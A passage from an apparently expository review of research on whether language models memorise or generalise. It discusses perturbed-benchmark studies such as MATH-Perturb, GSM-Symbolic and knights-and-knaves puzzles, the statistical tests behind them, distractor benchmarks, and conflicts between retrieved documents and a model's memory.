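Other researchers accept that RL generalises better and try to make SFT match it. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the SFT data for models that handle both images and text. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) changes the training objective to give less weight to examples the model predicts poorly. Memorisation-aware training does nearly the opposite, giving more weight to examples the model gets wrong when they are held out of training. Both approaches can make sense, because a badly predicted picture of a cow on sand illustrates the true rule, while a badly predicted word in a demonstration may be an arbitrary choice of phrasing.

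The slogan therefore seems too broad. SFT on bare answers under a single fixed instruction does fail when the instruction changes, and Lin and colleagues reproduced that failure. Given their results and those of Hou and colleagues, the training data explain the failure better than the training method does. But the evidence comes from fairly small open models, and a program can check every answer in the card game, navigation and Sokoban tasks. Lin and colleagues note that they tried only two tasks and two base models.

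### From small training runs to deployed models

One small model is enough to refute a general claim. If a four-layer transformer can store wrong sums and still add, then storing errors does not in itself destroy a rule. The cow classifier similarly refutes the idea that perfect accuracy on the training data proves a model has learned the rule. These examples do not establish how often either situation arises in a deployed system, which depends on the system's data and training.

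One important difference between these experiments and the training of large language models is repetition. The harm in the cow example arises when a model trains until it fits every exception. Developers of large language models commonly go through most of their text only once or twice, as Wu and colleagues note, so the models may never fit many rare exceptions. Fine-tuning is closer to the experiments because it often repeats a small dataset many times. Lin and colleagues, for instance, made 15 passes. The kind of error also differs. Du and colleagues planted random errors, whereas a popular misconception appears on many web pages in much the same form, so a model may learn it as if it were a rule.

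The methods are also hard to scale up. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks to estimate memorisation on ImageNet, which would take too much compute to repeat with a large language model. They tried a version on CIFAR-100 that needed less compute because it retrained only the last layer, but it failed completely to detect memorised examples. Planting invented facts in a pretrained model, as Wu and colleagues did, is more practical. The rest of the training data remains unknown, but the experimenter can be confident that it did not contain those facts.

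## Testing released models with altered versions of known tasks

Outsiders can test a released model for memorisation by altering an item it may have seen, such as a problem from a published test, and comparing its accuracy on the two versions. This method is useful because they cannot retrain the model with one example removed and seldom know what its training data contained. If the altered item is no harder, lower accuracy on it suggests that the model recalled the original answer instead of working it out.

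### Three kinds of alteration

How much worse a model does on an altered task depends on what the tester changed. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) discusses a competition problem in which ten people sit at a round table and three of them are picked at random. The solver must find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people, and ten of these give three consecutive seats, one for each person who could be in the middle. The answer is therefore 10/120, or 1/12.

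A tester might change only the wording, for example by turning the ten people into wedding guests, which leaves the answer at 1/12. A model that stored the problem word for word may now fail, but one that stored it more loosely will not. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, defines memorisation as near-exact retrieval that typically works only if the wording changes little. A light rewording is therefore a weak test, because a memorised answer may survive it.

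Changing the numbers changes the answer but not the method. With twelve people at the table, there are 220 possible trios, and 12 of them consist of three neighbours in a row, so the answer is 12/220, or 3/55. A model that memorised "1/12" gets this wrong, while one that learned to divide the number of people by the number of trios gets it right, whether or not it could explain why that works.

The tester can also change the rules or conditions so that the old method fails, even though the text hardly differs. In Huang and colleagues' version, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the second presenter sat next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit in a row, but with the second presenter in the middle, which happens in a third of such seatings. The correct answer is therefore 1/36, but a model that applies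 the old method gets 1/12.

| What the model learned | New wording | New numbers | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact text and its answer | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The answer, in any wording | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| A method for this type of problem | Right | Right | Wrong |
| How to tell which method applies | Right | Right | Right |

These are predictions for idealised models, and a real model may mix all four. Huang and colleagues call the error in the third row a new form of memorisation. It is also overgeneralisation, since the method gives right answers to many unseen problems.

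### Knights and knaves

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that automatically generates and alters logic puzzles. Each person in a puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver has to work out who is which from what they say.

Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says, "Ann is a knave and I am a knave." If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false and Ben would be a knight, but a knight cannot truthfully call himself a knave. So Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. Now suppose Ben says "or" instead of "and". If Ann were a knight, Ben would be a knave and his new statement would be true, which is impossible for a knave. So Ann is a knave and Ben is a knight. Changing one word reverses the answer, but the solver can still find it by trying each possibility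 and looking for a contradiction.

In general, let $B_i$ be true if person $i$ is a knight, and let $S_i$ be that person's statement. A solution has to satisfy

$$(B_1\Leftrightarrow S_1)\wedge(B_2\Leftrightarrow S_2)\wedge\dots\wedge(B_N\Leftrightarrow S_N).$$

The program makes puzzles with two to eight people. There are about 10^24 eight-person puzzles, so no model could store them all. The program also makes six altered versions of each puzzle. Two change the logic and the solution by replacing either a whole statement or part of one. The other four change the language by using uncommon personal names, renaming the two roles, reordering the statements, or swapping the roles so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth.

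Xie and colleagues define a memorisation score for a model $f$ on a set of puzzles $D$:

$$\operatorname{LiMem}(f;D)=\operatorname{Acc}(f;D)\times\big(1-\operatorname{CR}(f;D)\big)$$

Acc is the share of puzzles that the model solves. CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those that it still solves after alteration. The score is therefore the share of all puzzles that the model solves in their original form but fails to solve once altered. The hypothetical models below each attempt 200 puzzles.

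| Model | Solved | Still solved after alteration | Accuracy | Share of solved puzzles lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 108 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| B | 180 | 171 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| C | 20 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

Model A probably memorised many of its answers. Models B and C both have low memorisation scores, but only B can solve the puzzles. Xie and colleagues point out that a low score is a sign of reasoning only if accuracy is high.

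An unreliable solver can also get a fairly high score without having memorised anything. If a model solves any puzzle, old or new, with probability 0.8, it will fail the altered versions of about a fifth of the puzzles it solved, and score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Comparing a model's score on its training puzzles with its score on puzzles it has not seen is therefore more informative, and Xie and colleagues report both.

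Xie and colleagues first tested 17 released models. Apart from OpenAI's o1, none solved more than 70% of two-person puzzles or 11% of eight-person ones. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles with a given number of people. The models solved nearly all the easier training puzzles. Their memorisation scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on unseen ones, and reached about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles. Changes to the logic hurt performance more than changes to the language, except for swapping the roles, after which the models solved almost nothing and Llama3-8B's memorisation score was about 0.8. The researchers suggest that the models treat knights as truthful however the puzzle defines them.

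The memorisation score rose as fine-tuning went on, but so did accuracy on unseen puzzles. Llama3-8B also failed a smaller share of its solved training puzzles after they were altered. The score could still rise because it multiplies that share by accuracy on the training puzzles. In invented numbers, a model that solves 30% of its training puzzles and fails 80% of those after alteration scores 0.24. If it later solves 95% and fails 50% of those after alteration, it scores 0.475. The score has nearly doubled, but the share of puzzles the model solves in both versions has risen from 6% to 47.5%.

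Other results support the view that the models learned to reason. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally improved results on puzzles with other numbers. After fine-tuning on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only their final answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of unseen eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none before. Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer gave at least one person the wrong role, presumably by learning from the roles that were still right. GPT-4o-mini did not improve in that case, but it did when no more than half of the answers were wrong.

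A model with a high memorisation score may thus still have learned the rule. Xie and colleagues also tested whether they could predict which solved puzzles a model would fail once they were altered. For GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned with reasoning steps, a classifier using the puzzle's text, the reasoning and the model's response ranked a puzzle the model would fail above one it would still solve 79% of the time. For models fine-tuned on bare answers, the figure was only about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Whether a model recalls or reasons therefore seems to follow some pattern, but not one that a tester could easily identify from the puzzle.

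### New numbers and new rules in older models

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) altered the names and numbers in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths questions. It turned 100 of the test questions into templates with variables for people, foods, currencies and quantities, and added conditions, for instance that the answer must be a whole number. Filling in each template 50 times gave 50 parallel tests of 100 questions each. The table shows some of the results for the 100 original questions and the altered versions, in percent.

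| Model | Original questions | Altered versions, average | Standard deviation over the 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 3.6 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 1.6 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that all models did worse on the altered versions, but Llama3-8b-instruct and o1-mini did slightly better on them than on the 100 original questions. When only the names changed, average accuracy stayed close to the original. Changing the numbers lowered it more, as we would expect if the models had memorised answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally, and mention leaked test questions as a possible explanation for the higher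 original scores. They also added irrelevant sentences in another part of the study, which tests resistance to distractors.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks. One was addition, which they changed to base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten. For example, 25 + 46 is 71 in base 10 but 72 in base 9. They call such variants counterfactual tasks and intend the general procedure to stay the same, as carrying does here. Base 9 addition could count as a new method or as the old method with new numbers, depending on how abstractly one describes addition. A model has the right method only if it learned to carry at the base rather than at ten.

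A model might fail only because it misunderstood the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added an easy comprehension check for each task. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one (20 follows 18). The table gives GPT-4's percentage accuracy on five of the tasks when it was told to think step by step.

| Task | Altered rule | Usual version | Altered version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
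| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a Python program's output | Lists start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | Different rule for the number on the cards | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

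In the chess task, guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4 lost nearly all of its apparent skill. It scored highly on the checks, so it probably did not simply fail to notice the new rule. GPT-4 also did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but probably rarer in its training text. Wu and colleagues see this as an effect similar to memorisation.

But the gap narrowed when the prompt included worked examples. With 16 of them, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and reached 99.9% in base 8. On most tasks, the models did better than chance under the new rules, and models that were better at the usual tasks were mostly better at the altered ones too. Wu and colleagues therefore treat reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum.

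### MATH-Perturb

Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions, and had 12 PhD students write two new versions of each. The "simple" version has a new answer but can be solved by the original method, while the "hard" version requires a different method. Both had to stay as close as possible to the original text, and a second annotator checked each answer. The models could not use tools such as a code interpreter, because a brute-force program would solve many of the problems. The table gives percentage accuracy for 6 of the 18 models.

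| Model | Original | Simple alteration | Hard alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

MetaMath, a model specialised in mathematics, gives the clearest example of memorised answers. MATH has a training part, which developers may train on, and a test part, which they should not. After the simple alteration, MetaMath's accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from the training part but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on problems from the test part. If the new versions had simply been harder, it should have lost accuracy on both. Llama 3.1 8B shows a weaker version of this pattern, falling by about 10 points on the training part and rising by about 2 on the test part. The accuracy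 of o1-mini did not fall by as much as a point on either part.

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors each by o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attributed about 40% and 25% of them, respectively, to memorisation. Those are only about eight and five errors, so the estimates are rough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, sometimes reduced the problem about the ordered presenters to the original and answered 1/12. It got that problem right in half of 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind. Another problem originally asked for all integers that satisfy an equation, and the new version asked for the smallest. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini still listed them all.

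Outright copying was rare. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of errors on the hard versions repeated the original problem's answer, and Huang and colleagues found only one case where a model gave the same full response to both problems. More often, a model ignored the changed condition. Putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt helped nearly all models with the simple versions. With the hard versions, it corrected some answers but made others wrong, and most models gained less than 5 points overall.

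### Familiar answers in 2026

Newer models still sometimes give a familiar answer to a changed question. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compares famous probability paradoxes with disguised versions that have the same mathematical structure. Apart from Simpson's paradox, the models solved almost all of the famous versions, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised ones. Another item adapts the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and switching doors improves the contestant's chances. In the adapted version, switching is wrong, but several models still recommended it.

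*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) uses questions that look like riddles but have no trick, so the literal answer is correct. Nine state-of-the-art models looked for a trick in 82.7% of trials with genuine riddles and in 49.7% of trials with the trick-free ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually reasoned literally about the trick-free questions, while each of the other eight models looked for a trick in more than a third of those trials. The paper suggests that the models may be retrieving answers from memory. For the new riddles, overgeneralisation seems at least as good an explanation, because a model can learn from thousands of riddles to expect a trick without storing any one of them.

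*ReverseMath* (2026) alters known maths problems so that they ask for a different quantity, and models sometimes still give the original answer. In one example, the original answer was 20 and the new one was −1. The model correctly calculated −1, rejected this answer because a number of feet cannot be negative, and then made up a calculation that gave 20. The altered question was odd, so the objection was reasonable, but it does not explain why the model arrived at exactly 20. Such errors were more common on older benchmarks, such as MATH-500, than on newer ones, such as AIME2025, as one would expect if the models had seen the older problems more often.

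*MemoReason* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Its models answered questions about documents that kept familiar names but changed the numbers and dates. On questions that required reasoning, wrong answers repeated the original fact at a rate of only 1.95% to 3.22% across four models. This rate is averaged over questions, and those with no wrong answers count as zero, so the share among wrong answers alone may be higher. The documents also supply the new values, whereas a model given an altered paradox has to detect on its own that the usual solution no longer applies.

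Accuracy now drops less when only the numbers in a question are changed. Huang and colleagues mention an earlier study of similar design that found drops of 58% to 80%, and they saw nothing comparable in the newer models they tested. By 2024, o1-mini lost nothing on either *GSM-Symbolic* or the simple versions in *MATH-Perturb*. When the conditions of a question were changed, the stronger models in *MATH-Perturb* also lost less, about 16 points for o1-mini compared with 28 for GPT-4o. The 2026 papers show that the error persists, but they use different questions and models, so they cannot show how much rarer it has become.

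### Are the altered items harder?

A drop in accuracy is not evidence of memorisation if the new items are more difficult, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their hard versions are more difficult than the originals. Difficulty alone can have a large effect. When Mirzadeh and colleagues lengthened some questions with two more conditions that affected the answer, Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8% and GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 88.0%. Difficulty may therefore account for some or even most of the 16 points that o1-mini lost on the hard versions.

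Changing the numbers in a problem is easier to defend. *GSM-Symbolic* has slightly more three-digit answers than GSM8K, but Mirzadeh and colleagues checked two of the models and found that they added numbers of up to four digits nearly perfectly. Xie and colleagues went further by using the same program to generate the original and altered puzzles, so the two should be about equally hard. Comparing problems from the training and test parts of a dataset, as with MetaMath, is another good control, because any extra difficulty should affect both parts.

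Matching the difficulty of the original and altered tasks is hardest when the rules change, and Wu and colleagues concede that difficulty may have no objective measure. Base 11 has an extra digit to handle, and sums in base 9 are on average longer. Another of their tasks asks for a particular note of a famous melody in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues reply that needing the extra step may itself be a sign of reliance on the usual key. This is a reasonable reply for the melody task, but it doesn't address the extra digit in base 11.

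Testing people on the same items would show whether the altered ones are harder for them too. Wu and colleagues did not do this. They argue that people could adapt to new rules given enough time, though perhaps not under time pressure. *The Riddle Riddle* tested both people and models. A human baseline makes a drop in a model's accuracy easier to interpret, but it cannot establish its cause, since what is hard for a person may be easy for a model and vice versa. If people lost as much accuracy in base 9 as GPT-4 did, that might only mean that both had practised mainly in base 10.

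### Could the drop be chance?

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues found a significant difference between most models' original accuracy and their average accuracy over the 50 altered tests. They used a one-sample t-test, which treats the original accuracy as an exact figure. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected that the original 100 questions are also a sample, so a two-sample test would be more suitable.

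Phi-3.5-mini shows how much depends on this choice. Its accuracy fell by 5.9 points, from 88.0% to 82.1%. The 50 altered tests have a standard deviation of 3.38 points, so the standard error of their average is 3.38/√50, or about 0.48. Measured against that, the drop is about 12 standard errors, which looks conclusive. But an accuracy of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of its own:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88\times 0.12}{100}}\approx 0.032$$

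That is 3.2 percentage points, so the drop is only about 1.8 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. If we treat the original test as one more way of filling in the same 100 templates, its score is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average of the other 50, which is high but not extraordinary.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reply that extensive statistical testing would add little to their paper's main point. That reply is unsatisfying where the argument relies on drops of a few points. This matters less for Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 11.6 points, more than three times the standard deviation over its 50 tests. They also note that the original accuracy was on the high side for 21 of the 25 models. But those models all answered the same 100 questions, so if the original numbers were slightly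 easier, most models would have benefited.

A paired test makes better use of such data because it compares each altered item with its own original. In *MATH-Perturb*, GPT-4o solved 187 of the 279 original problems and 173 of the simple versions, a difference of 14. Suppose it lost 30 problems after alteration and gained 16. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20. With 60 losses and 46 gains, the difference would still be 14, but a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. Studies should therefore report how many items changed in each direction, as well as the two accuracies.

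### Published templates

Altered tests, like the tests they replace, can become less useful once models train on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and the questions they generated from them, and Xie and colleagues published their puzzle program. Developers may train on this material deliberately or include it in their data by accident. Filling in the templates with new numbers would expose a model that memorised the old answers, but not one that learned how to solve those 100 templates.

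Training on 10,000 generated puzzles took GPT-4o-mini to about 90% on unseen puzzles with four or five people. A tester who did not know about that training might take the score as a sign of general logical ability. Training on altered items does not always help with harder ones, though. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned a Phi-3.5 model on 10,000 questions with one extra condition, using templates that were not in the test. The model improved slightly on questions of that kind but did worse on questions with two extra conditions.

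Testers can keep their templates private or write new alterations for each round of testing. If the templates are private, others can't check the questions for errors, and writing new alterations by hand takes a lot of work. *MATH-Perturb* needed 12 people with advanced mathematical training for 279 pairs.

### What causes a drop

Even a large, statistically significant drop on items of equal difficulty shows that the model is brittle but not why. The model may have recalled the old answer, applied a method outside its range or missed the new condition. It may also have treated the change as a mistake and answered the original question, which is sometimes a reasonable reading of a famous puzzle with one odd detail. Comprehension checks help to rule out a misunderstanding of the instructions, but GPT-4's large gains from worked examples suggest that a model can pass such a check and still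 not fully use a skill it has.

A drop in accuracy on an altered task does not show that the model lacks the rule. Du and colleagues trained small models that gave memorised wrong answers to some sums but could still add. Conversely, a model whose accuracy holds up under rewording may still have stored the answer in a form that does not depend on the exact words.

Wrong answers are often better evidence of memorisation than the size of the drop in accuracy. A model that answers 1/12 to the question about the ordered presenters has very probably answered the original problem, since few other mistakes lead to that number. Recommending a switch in the altered Monty Hall problem is weaker evidence, because a model guessing between the two options would do so about half the time. Repeating the question many times, as Huang and colleagues did with 20 attempts, helps to distinguish a consistent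 error from an occasional one. A tester can also put the altered problem into an unfamiliar setting with the same mathematics. If the model then answers correctly, the altered problem's resemblance to the famous version probably caused the error.

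## Testing models with relevant facts mixed with noise

Exam questions usually contain only the information needed to answer them, but at work a person or an AI system is more likely to face a long file or a page of search results, parts of which are irrelevant, out of date or wrong. A model then has to pick out the relevant parts. If the text contradicts something the model memorised in training, it also has to choose which to rely on. Testers study both abilities by keeping the question the same and changing the material around it.

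### Irrelevant sentences in maths problems

A distractor is information that does not affect the right answer. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 fairly easy problems from GSM8K and added one distractor sentence at a time. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the solver has to find Jessica's current age (24). The distractor is that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica.

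Most of the sentences came from templates that varied the topic (such as a daily ride to the bus station or somebody's shoe size), the person (a neighbour of someone in the problem or a stranger) and the size of the number. All the combinations gave 58,052 altered problems, which the researchers call GSM-IC.

The models were OpenAI's Codex and GPT-3.5. Codex solved 95 of the 100 original problems when the prompt contained a worked example with reasoning. But of the problems that the models solved with standard prompts, they solved no more than 18% consistently across every kind of irrelevant sentence the researchers added. Accuracy was affected by how many words the irrelevant sentence shared with the problem, but the size of the number in it made little difference.

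The 18% comes from a strict measure, under which a model fails a problem if it fails any version of it. If a problem has 40 versions and a model has an independent 95% chance of solving each, it will solve all 40 only 13% of the time. When models made 20 attempts per problem, at least one attempt was correct for up to 99.7% of the altered problems, and taking the most common answer improved results for every prompting method. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information also helped, as did including some in the worked example.

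Mirzadeh and colleagues also wrote a set of problems called GSM-NoOp, which includes clauses that look relevant but don't affect the answer. For example, a baker might sell 30 loaves in the morning and 40 in the afternoon, five of them slightly smaller than usual. He has sold 70 loaves, but a model that uses every number may subtract five. Clauses like this lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues think this is probably because the problems in the training data contained only necessary information. If so, the models overgeneralised a pattern that holds in textbooks.

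Unlike Shi and colleagues, they found little benefit from examples. The models still struggled after seeing several solved versions of the same question, or several examples with similar irrelevant clauses. The two findings are compatible because telling a model it may ignore irrelevant information helps only if the model can recognise it, and a shoe size is easier to recognise as irrelevant than a remark about the loaves. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) describes another set, GSM-Plus, with distractors related to the problem's topic, and reports that they significantly reduced performance even in larger models.

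Readers may reasonably use a clause that the tester meant as noise, since people normally mention a detail because it matters. If the five loaves were burnt instead of small, a sensible reader might leave them out of the total, and it would then be wrong to accept only 70 as the answer. Giving the same problems to people would reveal such cases, although Shi and colleagues note that psychologists have found that irrelevant information also lowers the accuracy of some children and even adults.

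### Increasing the number of distractors

Measuring how accuracy changes as noise builds up requires varying the number of distractors, not just adding one sentence. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a program that generates problems with a set number of distractors and reasoning steps. The program first builds a network of quantities, with arrows showing which quantities depend on which. It then picks a chain of quantities that leads to the answer, attaches others that the answer does not need, and turns everything into sentences in a shuffled order.

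In one of the resulting problems, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T supermarkets, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question is how many meat markets there are. The solver needs to find 3, then 4, then 16. To keep the numbers small, all arithmetic is done modulo 5 (starting again from zero at every multiple of five), so the answer is 1. One distractor gives the number of supermarkets on a different campus. Another defines the number of seafood shops as the sum of all three quantities in the chain, so it depends on the relevant facts but doesn't help answer the question.

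The program behind the GSM-DC benchmark identifies which quantities are necessary, so the benchmark scores the whole solution as well as the final answer. Step accuracy requires every equation to be correct and to use only quantities that the model has already defined. Path accuracy ignores arithmetic errors and requires the model to use all the necessary quantities and no others.

Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five steps and 1 to 15 distractors, with 100 problems for each combination. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of distractors rose. On five-step problems, going from one distractor to 15 cut step accuracy from 43% to 19% for xAI's Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Final answers held up better, so distractors would cause less trouble for a user who needs only the answer than for one who has to check the working.

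The curves start at one distractor, so they do not show how much the first one lowered scores. Extra distractors also make the text longer, which might itself hurt performance. GPT-4.1 scored 26% with a single distractor, which suggests that the unusual arithmetic and strict marking already made the problems hard.

Yang and colleagues summarise the curves with a power law in which the error rate is proportional to $m^{\delta}$, where $m$ is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta they give $\delta\approx0.11$ with two steps and $\delta\approx0.49$ with five, and conclude that distractors do more harm in longer chains of reasoning. The second exponent does not fit the step accuracies above, because it would raise an error rate of 57% with one distractor to 57% × 15^0.49, or about 215%, with 15. The accuracies with one and 15 distractors imply an exponent of about 0.13. Unless the power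 law was fitted to another of the three measures, it is poor support for the conclusion.

Training can reduce the problem. Yang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. The table gives its step accuracy in percent for different kinds of training problem.

| Distractors in training | Tests with distractors, up to 15 steps | Tests with distractors, 16 to 22 steps | Tests without, up to 15 steps | Tests without, 16 to 22 steps |
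|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 13 | 82 | 17 |
| Few | 65 | 7 | 67 | 7 |
| Medium number | 66 | 7 | 69 | 10 |
| Many | 78 | 19 | 82 | 20 |
| Mixed | 73 | 15 | 78 | 16 |

The model trained without distractors (irrelevant sentences) lost more than half its accuracy when they appeared in the test. The model trained with many distractors lost only 4 points, and it matched the first model on problems without them. Using a separate model to score partial solutions, so that a search could continue from the best ones, added up to 6 points on the longer problems. Since the same program wrote the training and test distractors, the model may have learned to ignore sentences of that type rather than irrelevant information in general. Accuracy collapsed on problems with more steps than those in training, regardless of the kind of training data used.

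The six released models date from early 2025 or earlier, so their curves are weak evidence about whether models from late 2026 still fail in this way.

### When a document contradicts memory

Many AI systems search for documents and put them in the prompt before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model then has two sources for a fact, its memory and the document. To study which one it uses, a tester first records the model's answer to each question without a document, then asks again with a document that may contain an error.

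In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the document is right on 60 and the model's memory is right on 70. If the two are independent, the questions divide as follows.

| | Memory right | Memory wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document right | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Document wrong | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A system that always answers from the document scores 60, and one that always answers from memory scores 70. A system that always picks the right source when only one is right scores 42 + 18 + 28 = 88. A document that is less accurate than the system's memory can therefore raise its score by as much as 18 points, but only if the system chooses well between the two.

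The figure of 88 assumes that errors in the model's memory and errors in the document are independent. A model that always chose the right source would score no more than 70 if the document were right only where memory was also right, and 100 if each source were right on every question the other got wrong. Independence is doubtful in practice because the model learned from much the same web pages that the search returns, so a widespread error can appear in both.

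*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how six leading models of the time chose between their own answer and one in an accompanying document. Its more than 1,200 questions cover topics such as drug dosages and Olympic records, and the researchers altered the answers in the documents, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. The models replaced their own correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered value was far from the truth, and more often when their confidence in their original answer was low.

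At a rate of 60%, the system in the invented test would give wrong answers to about 17 of the 28 questions where only its memory is right. To match its score from memory alone, it would have to accept the document's answer on 17 of the 18 questions where only the document is right. A system that defers to documents this often gains almost nothing from them unless they are more reliable than its memory.

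The opposite error is to keep a memorised answer when the document correctly gives a different one. This may be less common, since wrong answers in *MemoReason*, another test with altered documents, seldom repeated the original fact. However, the two benchmarks count different things, and *ClashEval* counts following an altered document as a mistake, while *MemoReason* counts it as correct. Both can be reasonable, since a user may want the true dosage of a drug or the dosage given in a particular leaflet. The test instructions therefore have to specify which kind of answer is wanted.

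How much retrieved documents help also depends on how well known the subject is. Mallen, Asai and colleagues built the PopQA benchmark in 2022 from about 14,000 questions, and used Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. Models were much worse at recalling facts about obscure subjects, and larger models improved mainly on popular ones. Retrieved documents helped most with obscure subjects, while models without documents remained competitive on popular ones. A sensible policy is therefore to rely more on documents for obscure facts, provided that the system can tell which facts are obscure.

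Even text that does not contradict a stored fact can change whether a model recalls it. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives the example of asking Llama-3.1-8B to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of". On its own, this prompt produced words such as "love" and "football". After a sentence stating that the primary language of Russia is Russian, the top answers shifted to words such as "Spanish". The sentence about Russia does not contain the answer, and a tester might well have classed it as a distractor, but it showed the model what sort of answer to give. Random words and sentences on unrelated topics slightly lowered the score of the correct answer in all but one of the models.

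RGB, a benchmark that Chen, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests how models handle irrelevant documents, documents with false statements, questions that need several documents at once, and questions that none of the documents answers. In the last case, the model should decline to answer. The models handled irrelevant documents fairly well but had much more trouble with the other three cases.

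### Facts that change

A model may name the wrong holder of an office because it stored an earlier one or because it never learned any. Asking who holds the office now does not distinguish these causes unless the test also asks who held it on a past date. The table shows some answers a model might give in October 2026, with the most likely explanation for each.

| US president in June 2023 | US president now | Likely explanation |
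|---|---|---|
| Biden | Biden | Stale recall |
| Biden | Trump | Up-to-date information |
| Biden | Declines, or says when its information ends | Awareness of the limits of its memory |
| Trump | Trump | Old information that happens to be right again |
| Never held the office | Never held the office | Ignorance |

The fourth row is possible because Donald Trump was also president from 2017 to 2021. In 2026, a model whose training data ended in 2020 would correctly name the current president, and only the question about 2023 would show that its knowledge was out of date. Testers who want to detect stale recall should avoid offices that an earlier holder has returned to, or ask about several dates.

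The prompt should also give today's date, since a model cannot otherwise calculate how old its information is. Given that the date is October 2026, that its information ends in 2024 and that the United States elects a president every four years, a model can infer that the president's name it memorised may be wrong. A good answer here combines a memorised fact with a rule about how long such facts last.

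FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that Vu, Iyyer and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups questions by whether their answers never change, change over years or change within a year. If a model does well on permanent facts and badly on recent ones, old training data is a more likely cause than poor recall. Some questions rest on a false assumption, which a good answer should correct. The maintainers have to keep revising the answer key as answers change.

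A document may be as outdated as the model's memory. If both name the previous president as the current one, a system that checks one against the other will assign higher confidence to the wrong answer. Systems that store individual cases have an advantage because, as Ilievski and colleagues point out, their developers can add an explicit mechanism for forgetting entries that have become invalid. A neural network has no separate entry for the president that a developer could delete.

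### Facts that are missing from memory

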